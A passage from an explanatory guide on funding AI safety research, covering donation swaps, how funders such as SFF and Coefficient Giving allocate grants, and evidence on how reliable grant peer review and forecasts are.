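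In a donation swap, two people give to each other's charities. In Christiano's example, he plans to give MIRI $100,000. Somebody else gives MIRI $10,000 on his behalf, and he gives $90,000 to MIRI and $10,000 wherever the other person wants. Swaps help when one charity is easier to give to, or when tax rules or an employer's matching scheme favour it. Cotton-Barratt could have saved tax by donating to the Centre for Effective Altruism through a cut in the salary it paid him. He offered to swap with anyone planning to give there, and thought the two of them might save a few hundred dollars.

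Swaps can help a donor who prefers A and doubts B's agenda, but whose employer matches gifts only to B. The donor gives $10,000 to B and the employer adds $10,000. A partner who had planned to give B $20,000 gives it to A instead. B ends up with what it would have had anyway, and A gets $20,000 rather than the $10,000 the donor would have given directly. This works only if the partner would otherwise have given to B; if not, the donor has funded the agenda they doubt.

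### Where small gifts still matter

MIRI's recent fundraising shows how quickly a large donor can change the value of a small gift. In December 2025, $10,000 was about 0.3% of what its fundraiser brought in. Early in 2026, two donors together gave nearly four times the fundraiser's total. If they planned to bring MIRI's reserves up to a certain level whatever others gave, the December gifts partly just reduced the amount they had to give. If the response from smaller donors encouraged them, the December gifts did more than their size suggests. Small donors could hardly have known which was true, and they will face the same uncertainty more often if people made rich by AI start giving on a large scale.

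New wealth is most likely to reach groups that rich donors and their advisers already know, so small gifts to those groups will tend to change less. Grants too small for a foundation to investigate, such as a few months' pay for a student, will still depend on donors who know the recipient. Shulman noted that local knowledge is especially useful for informal gifts like these, but that donor-advised funds can't make them.

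Legal limits also keep large donors from crowding out some small gifts. Karnofsky gave to a political campaign in 2016 partly because the law capped what each person could contribute, so the wealthy donors he advised couldn't pay for everything. The same reasoning applies to a donor who has given up on a research agenda and wants to support candidates who favour AI regulation. Charities face a different rule, the US public support test, which requires many of them to get enough of their income from a broad range of donors. Bollard cited it in 2016 as one reason Open Philanthropy couldn't cover all the needs of an animal charity it admired. If a research group is close to failing that test, a few hundred small donations may allow a foundation to give it more.

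## How funders evaluate AI safety research groups

Donors who delegate their giving, or who wonder why a group is still short of money, need to know how large funders choose what to support. These funders combine opinions in different ways, so a research agenda that informed people disagree about may get a large grant from one funder and nothing from another, even if both ask the same people.

### Coefficient Giving

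Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these funders. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150M in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers. That is about ten times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in its four general support grants. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a single grant of $36M to the nonprofit Redwood Research. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple gave more than $600M across all causes in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

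Its staff look for projects as well as waiting for applications. The MATS advertisement describes grantmakers who assess how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interview outside experts, and try to persuade researchers to take the project on. Before they publish a call for proposals, they review the literature and ask many people outside the organisation for their opinions. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists one such call, which covers 21 research areas and starts with a 300-word expression of interest. The directory puts the call's expected budget at roughly $40M.

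A funder that publishes a list of research areas has formed much of its opinion about research agendas before anyone applies. An applicant in a listed area mainly has to show that its team can do the project. A group working on something else probably has to persuade the funder that its area is worth funding first, which is much harder to do in 300 words.

For one funding call, now closed, Coefficient Giving aimed to respond within six to eight weeks. It might consult outside advisers, and a grant investigator would then evaluate each promising proposal in depth and work with the applicant on the plan and budget. When advice conflicts, an investigator doesn't have to follow the majority. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy gave one enthusiastic review of MIRI's logical induction paper more weight than several unenthusiastic reviews of earlier work.

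Coefficient Giving did not plan to give feedback on most of the proposals it rejected. A rejected group may not know whether the funder disliked its research or was short of time or money, so other donors can't learn much by asking it.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It asks a group of outsiders, called recommenders, to evaluate applications. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI and has been a recommender three times, says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created SFF largely to have others make these decisions, so that people he met would stop trying to raise money from him.

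The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33M in recommended grants. Twelve recommenders worked across three tracks. The Main Track covers everything, the Freedom Track covers ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people. Recommenders often evaluated applications meant for tracks other than their own.

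| Track | Recommenders | Expected total | Actual total | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6M–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |

A further $3.58M came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's opinions.

The average Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. Tallinn leaves most of the work of comparing groups to the recommenders, but he tells the software how much he values deferring to each of them. In 2025 he could also make some final adjustments to the grants.

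For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20M to $40M, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to announce its main recommendations in September. An applicant must be a charity, a company or a project hosted by a charity, and it must have a team, a budget and a plan for having an impact.

Applicants also usually need the support of a speculator, someone chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. Speculators can approve small grants quickly, and a group that gets one is guaranteed consideration in the full round. Recommenders can add other applications but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculator's support. A group with an unusual agenda therefore usually has to convince a speculator before the recommenders will discuss it.

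Speculators and recommenders sometimes disagree. In 2025, speculators approved about $434,000 for the Center for AI Safety before the recommenders settled on $289,000. Across the round, speculators paid out about $590,000 more than the recommenders would have given the same groups.

### How one enthusiast can fund a group

Each SFF recommender draws a curve for every group, showing how much good they think another dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve can fall or stay level but not rise. In the 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. Software then allocated the recommenders' shares in turns, $1,000 at a time.

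Suppose two recommenders, Priya and Karl, each direct $500,000. Priya values the first dollar to agenda B's group at 10 points and the first dollar to agenda A's group at 6 points. Karl values the first dollar to A's group at 8 points and thinks money for B's group is worthless. Each positive value falls linearly as the group receives more money, reaching zero at $1M.

1. On the first turn, $1,000 of Priya's money goes to B and $1,000 of Karl's goes to A.
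2. The software moves along both recommenders' curves, counting everything each group has received so far, no matter who directed it.
3. After they have each spent $250,000, Priya values the next dollar at 7.5 points in B and 4.5 in A, so her money keeps going to B.
4. When the money runs out, she still values B's next dollar at 5 points and A's at 3. Both groups have received $500,000.

B gets half the money although one of the two evaluators thinks it should get none. Karl can change this only by persuading Priya or by persuading Tallinn to trust her less. If Tallinn gave her $200,000 to direct and Karl $800,000, B would get $200,000. Priya can't gain by exaggerating, because doubling all her numbers wouldn't change their order.

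In 2021, recommenders couldn't enter negative values. If Karl thought B was dangerous, he could say so in the discussion, but the software would treat him as if he thought B was merely useless. This exposes the process to the unilateralist's curse, so it works much better for doubted agendas that would at worst waste money than for those that might cause harm.

Recommenders can also affect each other's budgets. If Priya and Karl both admire a third group, the one who ranks it higher tends to pay for it, which leaves the other more money for personal favourites. A recommender could exploit this by giving a popular group a low value and letting someone else fund it, so the process works well only if recommenders resist doing so.

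### Who supported MIRI in 2025

About a third of the grants on SFF's 2025 list (30 of 88) came entirely from one track. AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, received $200,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the other tracks. PIBBSS, another research nonprofit, received about $1M from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. Receiving nothing from a track doesn't always mean a group was rejected, since a recommender may like a group but run out of money before reaching it.

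MIRI was due to receive $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. The low Main Track figure may mean only that two of that track's six recommenders couldn't support MIRI, rather than that the tracks strongly disagreed about it. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both Main Track recommenders, and SFF has barred recommenders from funding groups in which they have a conflict of interest.

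The simulated recommender gave MIRI, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp nothing. It averages all the recommenders' curves, weighted to give each person equal influence, so it tends to favour groups that many people like moderately. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender.

Agent foundations, the kind of research MIRI's funders had doubted, also received a fair amount of money. A network for people in the field got $244,000 in two grants, Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory got $140,000, and the Eisenstat Research Program, which MIRI partly hosts, got $593,000. Mowshowitz, who was in the Freedom Track, says he values agent foundations and other research outside the mainstream. But SFF publishes its figures by track, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money he directed.

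About $1.39M of MIRI's $1.6M from SFF was a matching pledge, which depended on other people's donations. Groups that agreed to take money in this form got a higher evaluation because the outside gifts would add to the grant's effect. Even an enthusiastic recommender's support could depend partly on donors who hadn't read the application. A small gift gives the donor more influence than usual if it releases matching money that would otherwise go unclaimed, but it releases nothing extra if other people's gifts would have secured the full match anyway.

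The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also publishes what its recommenders would have done with a bigger budget. According to *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), with an extra $5M, MIRI would have received $30,000 and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, $220,000. With an extra $15M, MIRI would have received $160,000 and METR $1.21M. These figures are closer than the original grants to the value of an additional donation, and a donor can use them without finding out how much money each group already has. But they reflect what twelve people believed in 2025, and MIRI has received large gifts since then.

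### Averaging opinions

In 2019, Open Philanthropy set up a committee of staff and outside advisers to decide the size of grants to its largest effective altruism grantees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the groups and met to discuss it and how much more money each group could use. Each member then proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, and could leave part of it unspent. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It used this process to set the size of MIRI's grants in 2019 and 2020.

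Suppose Priya and Karl were the committee and had $1M to divide. Priya would give B money until the next dollar did as much good in A, which happens at $625,000 for B and $375,000 for A. Karl would give all $1M to A. The average gives B $312,500. The same opinions lead to quite different grants under different rules:

| Rule | A's group | B's group |
|---|---|---|
| Each person directs half the money | $500,000 | $500,000 |
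| Average the two proposals | $687,500 | $312,500 |
| Fund only what both support | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Open Philanthropy preferred averages to majority or consensus decisions because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. But averaging gives members a reason to exaggerate. If one member of a five-person committee wants a group to get $200,000 and the others want it to get nothing, that member can get that result by proposing $1M. Taking the median would remove this incentive, but the group would then get nothing.

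Open Philanthropy called the committee an experiment and said why it was needed. It had struggled to decide the size of each grant, and it didn't understand its grantees' strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to provide the oversight it thought it owed them as a major funder. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these groups. Someone who gave to MIRI in 2019 because Open Philanthropy had just done so was therefore relying on an evaluation that Open Philanthropy considered not thorough enough. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two staff teams.

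The Long-Term Future Fund averages scores instead of sums of money. As the fund described its process in 2023, one manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was then 2.9. Scores of +5, +5 and 0 average 3.3, so the fund makes the grant. If the third manager thinks the project is harmful and gives it −3, the average falls to 2.3 and the fund turns it down. Managers can therefore score a harmful project lower than a useless one, which SFF's curves did not allow in 2021, but a single enthusiast has much less power than under SFF's system.

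### Government and company money

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that the fund had more than £27M and was making its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. A second round was due to open in the summer. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that most projects receive between £50,000 and £1M, and some also get computing resources and expert advice. The institute oversees the selection, and a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grants.

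OpenAI supplied £5.6M, about a fifth of the total. It says its money doesn't affect which projects the institute chooses, and that it wants independent teams to pursue ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. It also wants some research to remain useful if today's dominant methods fail. OpenAI is therefore paying for approaches it may not believe in. The fund's subjects range from cryptography to economics, so its evaluators have to compare work that few of them can fully judge.

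Project grants suit a funder that doubts a group's wider agenda, because it can pay for one piece of work on a question it cares about without endorsing the team's other beliefs. But these grants give researchers less freedom to follow ideas they can't yet explain, and Anna Salamon thought that freedom was what they needed most.

AI developers have also set up a joint fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund totals just over $10M, much less than Coefficient Giving grants each year.

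### What a doubtful funder can still judge

Not all funders publish scoring rules, but their explanations of past grants mention many of the same considerations. Some of these considerations depend much less than others on whether the group's research agenda is right.

| Criterion | Evidence a funder can use | Can a funder who doubts the agenda judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the agenda | The argument linking the research to safer AI | No, since this is usually what the doubt is about |
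| Past output | Papers, software, changes in policy | Partly; the quality of a result is easier to judge than its importance |
| Quality of the people | Earlier work, interviews | Mostly |
| References | Opinions of people who know the group | Yes, if the referees don't all share the group's beliefs |
| Management | Accounts, staff turnover, whether projects finish | Yes |
| Effect on the supply of researchers | What former staff and trainees do next | Yes, if their skills are useful elsewhere |
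| Risk of harm | Plans for publication and security | Partly; some harms matter only if the research works |

Management is probably the easiest criterion to check. When the Singularity Institute lost a fifth of its annual budget to theft, a funder could worry about that without having an opinion about Friendly AI. But good management can't make up for a mistaken research agenda, so checking it is more useful for ruling groups out than for choosing which to fund.

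Past output is harder to use. A correct theorem may still be irrelevant to safety. Policy work may have a clear aim, but the evidence that it succeeded may be private. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) recommends the Effective Institutions Project partly because Mowshowitz had seen evidence that it helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but that evidence is confidential, so readers can't check it.

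References depend heavily on personal connections. In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders had so little time that a group could benefit a great deal if a recommender knew its staff or trusted somebody who did. Such personal knowledge can be more informative than anything in an application, but relying on it favours people already in the field's social circle. An outsider with an unusual agenda may have nobody to vouch for the idea or the person.

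In 2016, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI for its effect on the supply of researchers, but evaluators disagree about how much weight to give such effects. Mowshowitz gave training programmes low priority in 2024 and 2025 because he saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected other recommenders to favour training. MATS Research received $289,000 in SFF's 2025 round, all from the Main Track. Leaving training to other funders works only when evaluators compare their plans, because if they all expected someone else to fund it, no one would.

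Mowshowitz also thinks funders should consider more than what the next dollar will do. If they consider only that, groups have an incentive to put their best work at risk, because donors rush to save whatever is about to close, and a group that protects its main programme looks less urgent. He wants funders to reward exceptional past work and trust the people who did it with their next project. For a doubtful funder, this is easier than judging a new agenda, but a team that succeeded at one thing can still be wrong about what to do next.

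### How little time evaluators have

Mowshowitz spent well over the required number of hours on SFF's 2024 round, but he says he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications. "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable", he wrote, and he repeated the warning word for word a year later. SFF received more than twice as many applications in 2024 as in 2021, and he thought their quality was higher. He had struggled to find enough good places for the money in 2021, but by 2025 many good groups wanted to grow faster than SFF could fund.

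Under SFF's 2026 rules, recommenders need only skim each application that has a speculator's support. A hypothetical recommender with 80 hours and 160 applications could give each one half an hour, but would then have no time for meetings. In practice, they might skim 130 applications for ten minutes each and spend almost two hours on each of the other 30.

Short evaluations will most hurt groups whose agendas take a long time to understand. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research in 2016 and was still unsure about it. A recommender who spends two hours on a similar agenda will probably rely on an earlier opinion or a colleague's. SFF's process can still fund the group if one of twelve people happens to know the work well, which may be the best argument for letting enthusiasts act alone.

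Coefficient Giving has full-time staff, but it also has far more money to allocate. According to the MATS advertisement, fellows can help lead grant investigations and work on strategy for a team that gives away more than $150M a year. Fellows work with a mentor and may be very capable, but donors shouldn't assume that a specialist has spent months on every grant.

### Independent comparisons of charities

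Each December from 2016 to 2021, Ben Hoskin, writing as Larks, published an independent review that small donors could read. It surveyed the year's AI safety research and compared the organisations that had produced it, including how much money they had. Hoskin wrote his own donation decision in a simple code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

No single publication does the same job now. Arb Research's annual review covers the research but doesn't advise donors where to give. Mowshowitz's guides come closest to a comparison of charities. He sorts groups by subject and gives each one a confidence level and an estimate of how much funding it needs. A "low" estimate means less than about $250,000 would probably be enough, and a "high" one means the group could make good use of more than $2M. Donors can also search and sort the 2025 edition on a website.

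Mowshowitz's guides are candid but less independent than Larks's reviews. He learned about many of the groups as an SFF recommender, so a donor who follows both SFF and his guide may count one opinion twice. He lists his own organisation first, and his top recommendation in 2025 was Lightcone Infrastructure, to which he discloses ties. He doesn't say which groups he left out as poor choices, so a doubted group may be missing because he examined it and disagreed, because it asked not to be included, or because he had never heard of it.

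He advises readers to fund only what they themselves think is effective, whatever his own view. He also tells them to look for work they know about personally and large funders don't, since the most obviously good opportunities probably already have funding. But he warns small donors against spending more time on research than the size of their gift justifies. He considers groups that pass donations on to others a reasonable choice for people who don't want to do much research, though he thought they were clearly the wrong choice for SFF's own money.

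*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis, classifies the groups on SFF's list using brief checks of their websites and finds that 86% of the money went to AI. That figure includes policy, journalism and training, so the share for technical research is smaller. The analysis helps a donor see what SFF neglects, but it doesn't assess whether the grants were good.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund Lightcone even though its own recommenders had found the group highly effective. He has ties to Lightcone, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, a group can pass a funder's evaluation and still get no grant. SFF recommended $1.3M for Lightcone in 2025.

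### Funders whose wealth depends on AI

Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. The projection covers all causes, so only part of the money would go to AI safety. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has now listed.

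Grantmakers may find it harder to evaluate groups than to fund them if even a small part of this money arrives. Mowshowitz wrote that most groups were already trying to double their staff in 2025. He also thought the coming money strengthened the case for training researchers and starting new groups, which he had given low priority. Donors with more money than good proposals will be tempted to lower their standards, and an agenda they doubt could then get funding without anyone becoming more convinced by it.

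Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India reports that he and his wife moved their stake, worth an estimated $500M in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. They can't profit personally from the shares, but their charitable budget still grows if Anthropic does well. A donor who cares about research that criticises AI companies may want to check whether the group has other sources of money.

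Several funders could also lose wealth at the same time. Chen, who co-founded the regranting platform Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. A group with grants from both SFF and Coefficient Giving may therefore be less secure than it looks, and a small donor whose income doesn't depend on AI could be especially useful to it after a crash. Chen's discussion also includes the possibility that safety funding would matter much less then.

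## How well reviewers and funders predict which research succeeds

Funders rely on forecasts of how research will turn out, and so does a donor who gives agenda B a 10% chance. Donors should seldom fund an agenda they doubt if such forecasts are usually right, but if the forecasts are mostly noise, donors can give their doubt less weight and decide on other grounds, such as how much money the group already has. The best evidence comes from medicine and energy, where public funders judge thousands of proposals and researchers can later count the resulting papers, patents and companies.

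### How far reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks small groups of scientists to score grant applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) copied this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement among reviewers in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

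Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't make their verdicts more dependable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, individual reviewers scored 0.08, according to slides by Carnes and Pier (2017). After panels had met, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Committee members may therefore agree only because they have talked to each other. A donor who hears that a whole committee rejected agenda B could ask what the members thought before they met.

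The experiment makes reviewers look worse than they are, because all 25 applications had already won funding. In these studies, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If the applications are all good, that share will be small however carefully reviewers read them.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, avoided this problem by collecting 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications, both successful and unsuccessful, to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

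Some studies find more agreement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* mostly cites figures of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, but also one of 0.80. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement about applications to a European research programme, and suggests that the applications' high quality may partly explain it. Reviewers who give almost every application a high score will seldom differ by much, even if they can't tell which applications are best. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest disagreements and the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

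Reliability indicates how far to trust one opinion. Suppose applications score 5 out of 7 on average and one reviewer gives an application 3. If the reliability of a single review is 0.23, the best guess at what a large group of such reviewers would give is 4.5:

5 + 0.23 × (3 − 5) ≈ 4.5

In the running example, if the donor's estimates are as reliable as one review and the typical agenda has a 12.5% chance of being right, the same correction lowers the donor's 15% for agenda A to 13.1% and raises the 10% for agenda B to 11.9%. A is still ahead, but by 1.2 units per $1M instead of 5, so a much smaller further benefit would justify funding B. A donor who has studied both agendas closely should make a smaller correction, and one who has already allowed for their own unreliability should make none.

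### Whether better scores lead to better research

Among research grants funded by the NIH, those with better review scores tended to produce more successful research. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared scores with later results for more than 130,000 NIH project grants funded from 1980 to 2008. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations. This held after they controlled for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, institutions and career stages, so the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, grants with scores ten points worse were 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent.

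In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed the 102,740 grants in these data with percentile scores of 20 or better and concluded that, within this group, the scores were a poor guide to productivity. This range matters most when a funder can support only about a tenth of applications.

Both analyses can be right, because researchers with data on enough grants can detect a tendency too weak to help anyone choose between two proposals. Suppose about two-thirds of grants earn between a third and three times the typical number of citations (an invented spread). If a worse score lowers the typical number by 15%, the grant with the worse score will still earn more citations than the better-scored grant about 46% of the time.

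These studies don't follow rejected applications, so they can't show how much good research reviewers turned away or how much bad research they stopped. They also rely on citations, which measure attention from other researchers and so depend partly on the size of the field. Interpretability has far more researchers than agent foundations, so a routine interpretability paper may get more citations than an excellent agent foundations paper. A paper built on a false premise can also be widely cited for years.

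Reviewers may be better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Some of this gap would appear even if reviewers chose at random. If each reviewer approved 20% of applications, the second would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the approvals.

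University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors proposed a modified lottery, in which reviewers would remove the weaker proposals and the funder would choose among the rest at random. In the running example, tossing a coin between A and B gives up 2.5 units per $1M if the donor's original estimates are right, and about 0.6 units after the correction for reliability. A lottery would also let the funder learn what its money achieves by following both winners and losers, who should be similar on average and so can be compared fairly. But reviewers would still decide which proposals enter the lottery, and they might exclude an agenda that most of them doubt.

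### When the critic works on a rival approach

Funders often send a proposal to someone who knows its subject well. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how this affects scores. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Because the assignment was random, the specialists' lower scores can't have come from receiving worse proposals.

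The scores alone don't show who was right. Specialists may notice real flaws that others miss, or they may hold familiar work to a higher standard. Novel proposals may also deserve lower scores on average, since many new ideas fail. A donor can conclude that an unusual agenda will tend to get worse reviews than a conventional one of the same quality, but can't tell how large a correction to make.

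Specialists don't agree with each other especially well either. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among hand-picked experts than among general panel members, though they had predicted less. This may be because experts know more about where informed people differ, or because funders send them the most complicated applications.

Suppose agenda B's harshest critic works on agenda A. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close the evaluator's subject was to the applicant's, not whether the two were rivals, so their result only partly applies here. It still gives the donor a reason to discount the critic's overall verdict somewhat and to look harder at the particular objections. The donor can ask B's researchers or a third person to respond to a specific objection, such as "The theory needs more computing power than any real system will have", but "This is unpromising"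 gives them nothing specific to answer.

Pier's team had a similar reason for separating objections from scores. In Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, they say that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. The Norwegian data suggest that a donor would gain only a little by asking one critic to rank several agendas so that the critic's general harshness cancels out. Adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual severity reduced disagreement by about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

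### When reviewers disagree widely

A split among reviewers could mean that a proposal is risky but brilliant, or only that reviews are noisy. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, has often assumed the first. Its programme directors are technical experts, usually hired for three years, who receive outside reviews of each proposal but don't have to follow them. A former programme director writes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation* that the staff narrowed the early applications to those with "at least one extremely enthusiastic reader".

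In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024), Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, with three reviews each on average. Directors chose 31% of them. Between two proposals with the same average score, they tended to choose the one reviewers disagreed about more. They seem to have cared mainly about the highest score, since the lowest made almost no difference after controlling for it. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when the scores were equal.

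Goldstein and Kearney then looked at 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million. If the directors had taken the proposals with the highest average scores, 55% of these projects would have gone unfunded. About three-quarters of the 165 had produced at least one early sign of progress: a publication, a patent application, or a market result such as private investment. The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on most measures.

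That finding is imprecise. The low-scoring projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the data are compatible with anything from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects whose worst review was especially low were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but this was one of 15 such comparisons, and one or two of those may stand out by chance. The outcome data end in early 2016, long before anyone could tell whether a project had changed the energy system. The paper discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

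The low-scoring projects were also a selected group, because an expert had read the criticism and decided to fund them anyway. The study therefore gives some support to letting a knowledgeable person overrule the reviewers, but not to choosing low-scoring proposals at random. It also can't show how the high-scoring proposals that directors didn't fund would have done.

A donor who hears that agenda B has one enthusiastic supporter should ask how many people looked at it. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of loving an agenda whose premises are right and a 10% chance of loving one whose premises are wrong, and that reviewers judge independently. The donor starts with a 10% credence in B and learns only that at least one reviewer loved it:

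| Number of reviewers | Chance of at least one enthusiast if the premises are right | Chance if they are wrong | Donor's new credence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 21% |
| 12 | 99% | 72% | 13% |

The news lifts B above agenda A's 15% if there are three reviewers but not if there are twelve, because at least one of twelve will probably be enthusiastic about even a mistaken agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in 2025, though not all of them will have read every application. The calculation treats all enthusiasm alike, so it understates the evidence from an enthusiast who knows the subject and can answer the other reviewers' objections.

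### A check on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

Few of these measures transfer easily to AI safety, where success is harder to check. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out how 23 of the fund's grants had turned out at least two years after it made them. The grants came from two rounds and totalled $803,650. Not all were for AI safety research; one supported a community centre in Moscow.

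| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. The six he could find little about had received 36% of the money. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest, so 11 grants had no verdict. Across all 28 grants, the success rate was 39% if those 11 all failed and 79% if they all succeeded. Both figures also depend on one person's judgement of what to expect from each grant.

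Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums. At first he was inclined to treat a lack of visible results as failure, but when he followed up some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate. He kept most individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the person it described, so others can't check them.

He did publish his assessment of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he pointed out that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which nobody had measured. View counts, like citation counts, are easy to collect but may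 have little to do with what the donor wants.

Sempere put the overall success rate at 30 to 40%. This disappointed him at first, but he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate alone doesn't show whether it was, because a funder looking for a few enormous successes could do very well with a rate of 5% or badly with 50%, depending on how much the successes achieve. He also didn't follow the applicants the fund had rejected, so his results don't show whether the managers chose better than chance.

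The sample is also narrow. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), one of the two rounds had 21 grantees, and the fund had reopened applications for it after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Readers told Sempere that the fund had changed a lot by 2021. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor to it had already done a similar check.

### What scoring forecasts could show

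Funders can test themselves more strictly by writing down a probability when they make a grant and scoring it later. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Somebody who gives a group a 70% chance of publishing a paper within a year scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A donor who plans to delegate could ask a grantmaker for a record of such forecasts, including the ones that scored badly.

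A good score on questions like these would show that the grantmaker understands the groups. It would be much weaker evidence that the grantmaker can judge research agendas, because a group can publish on time and still be working on the wrong problem. Forecasts about the agendas themselves would take far longer to test. Suppose a funder gives each of many agendas a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 15%. By the usual statistical standards, the funder would need clear results from roughly 300 agendas to have a good chance of noticing the mistake. The field has had far fewer than that, and the donor's preference for A over B depends on the same five-percentage-point difference.

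### When the doubt is about competence

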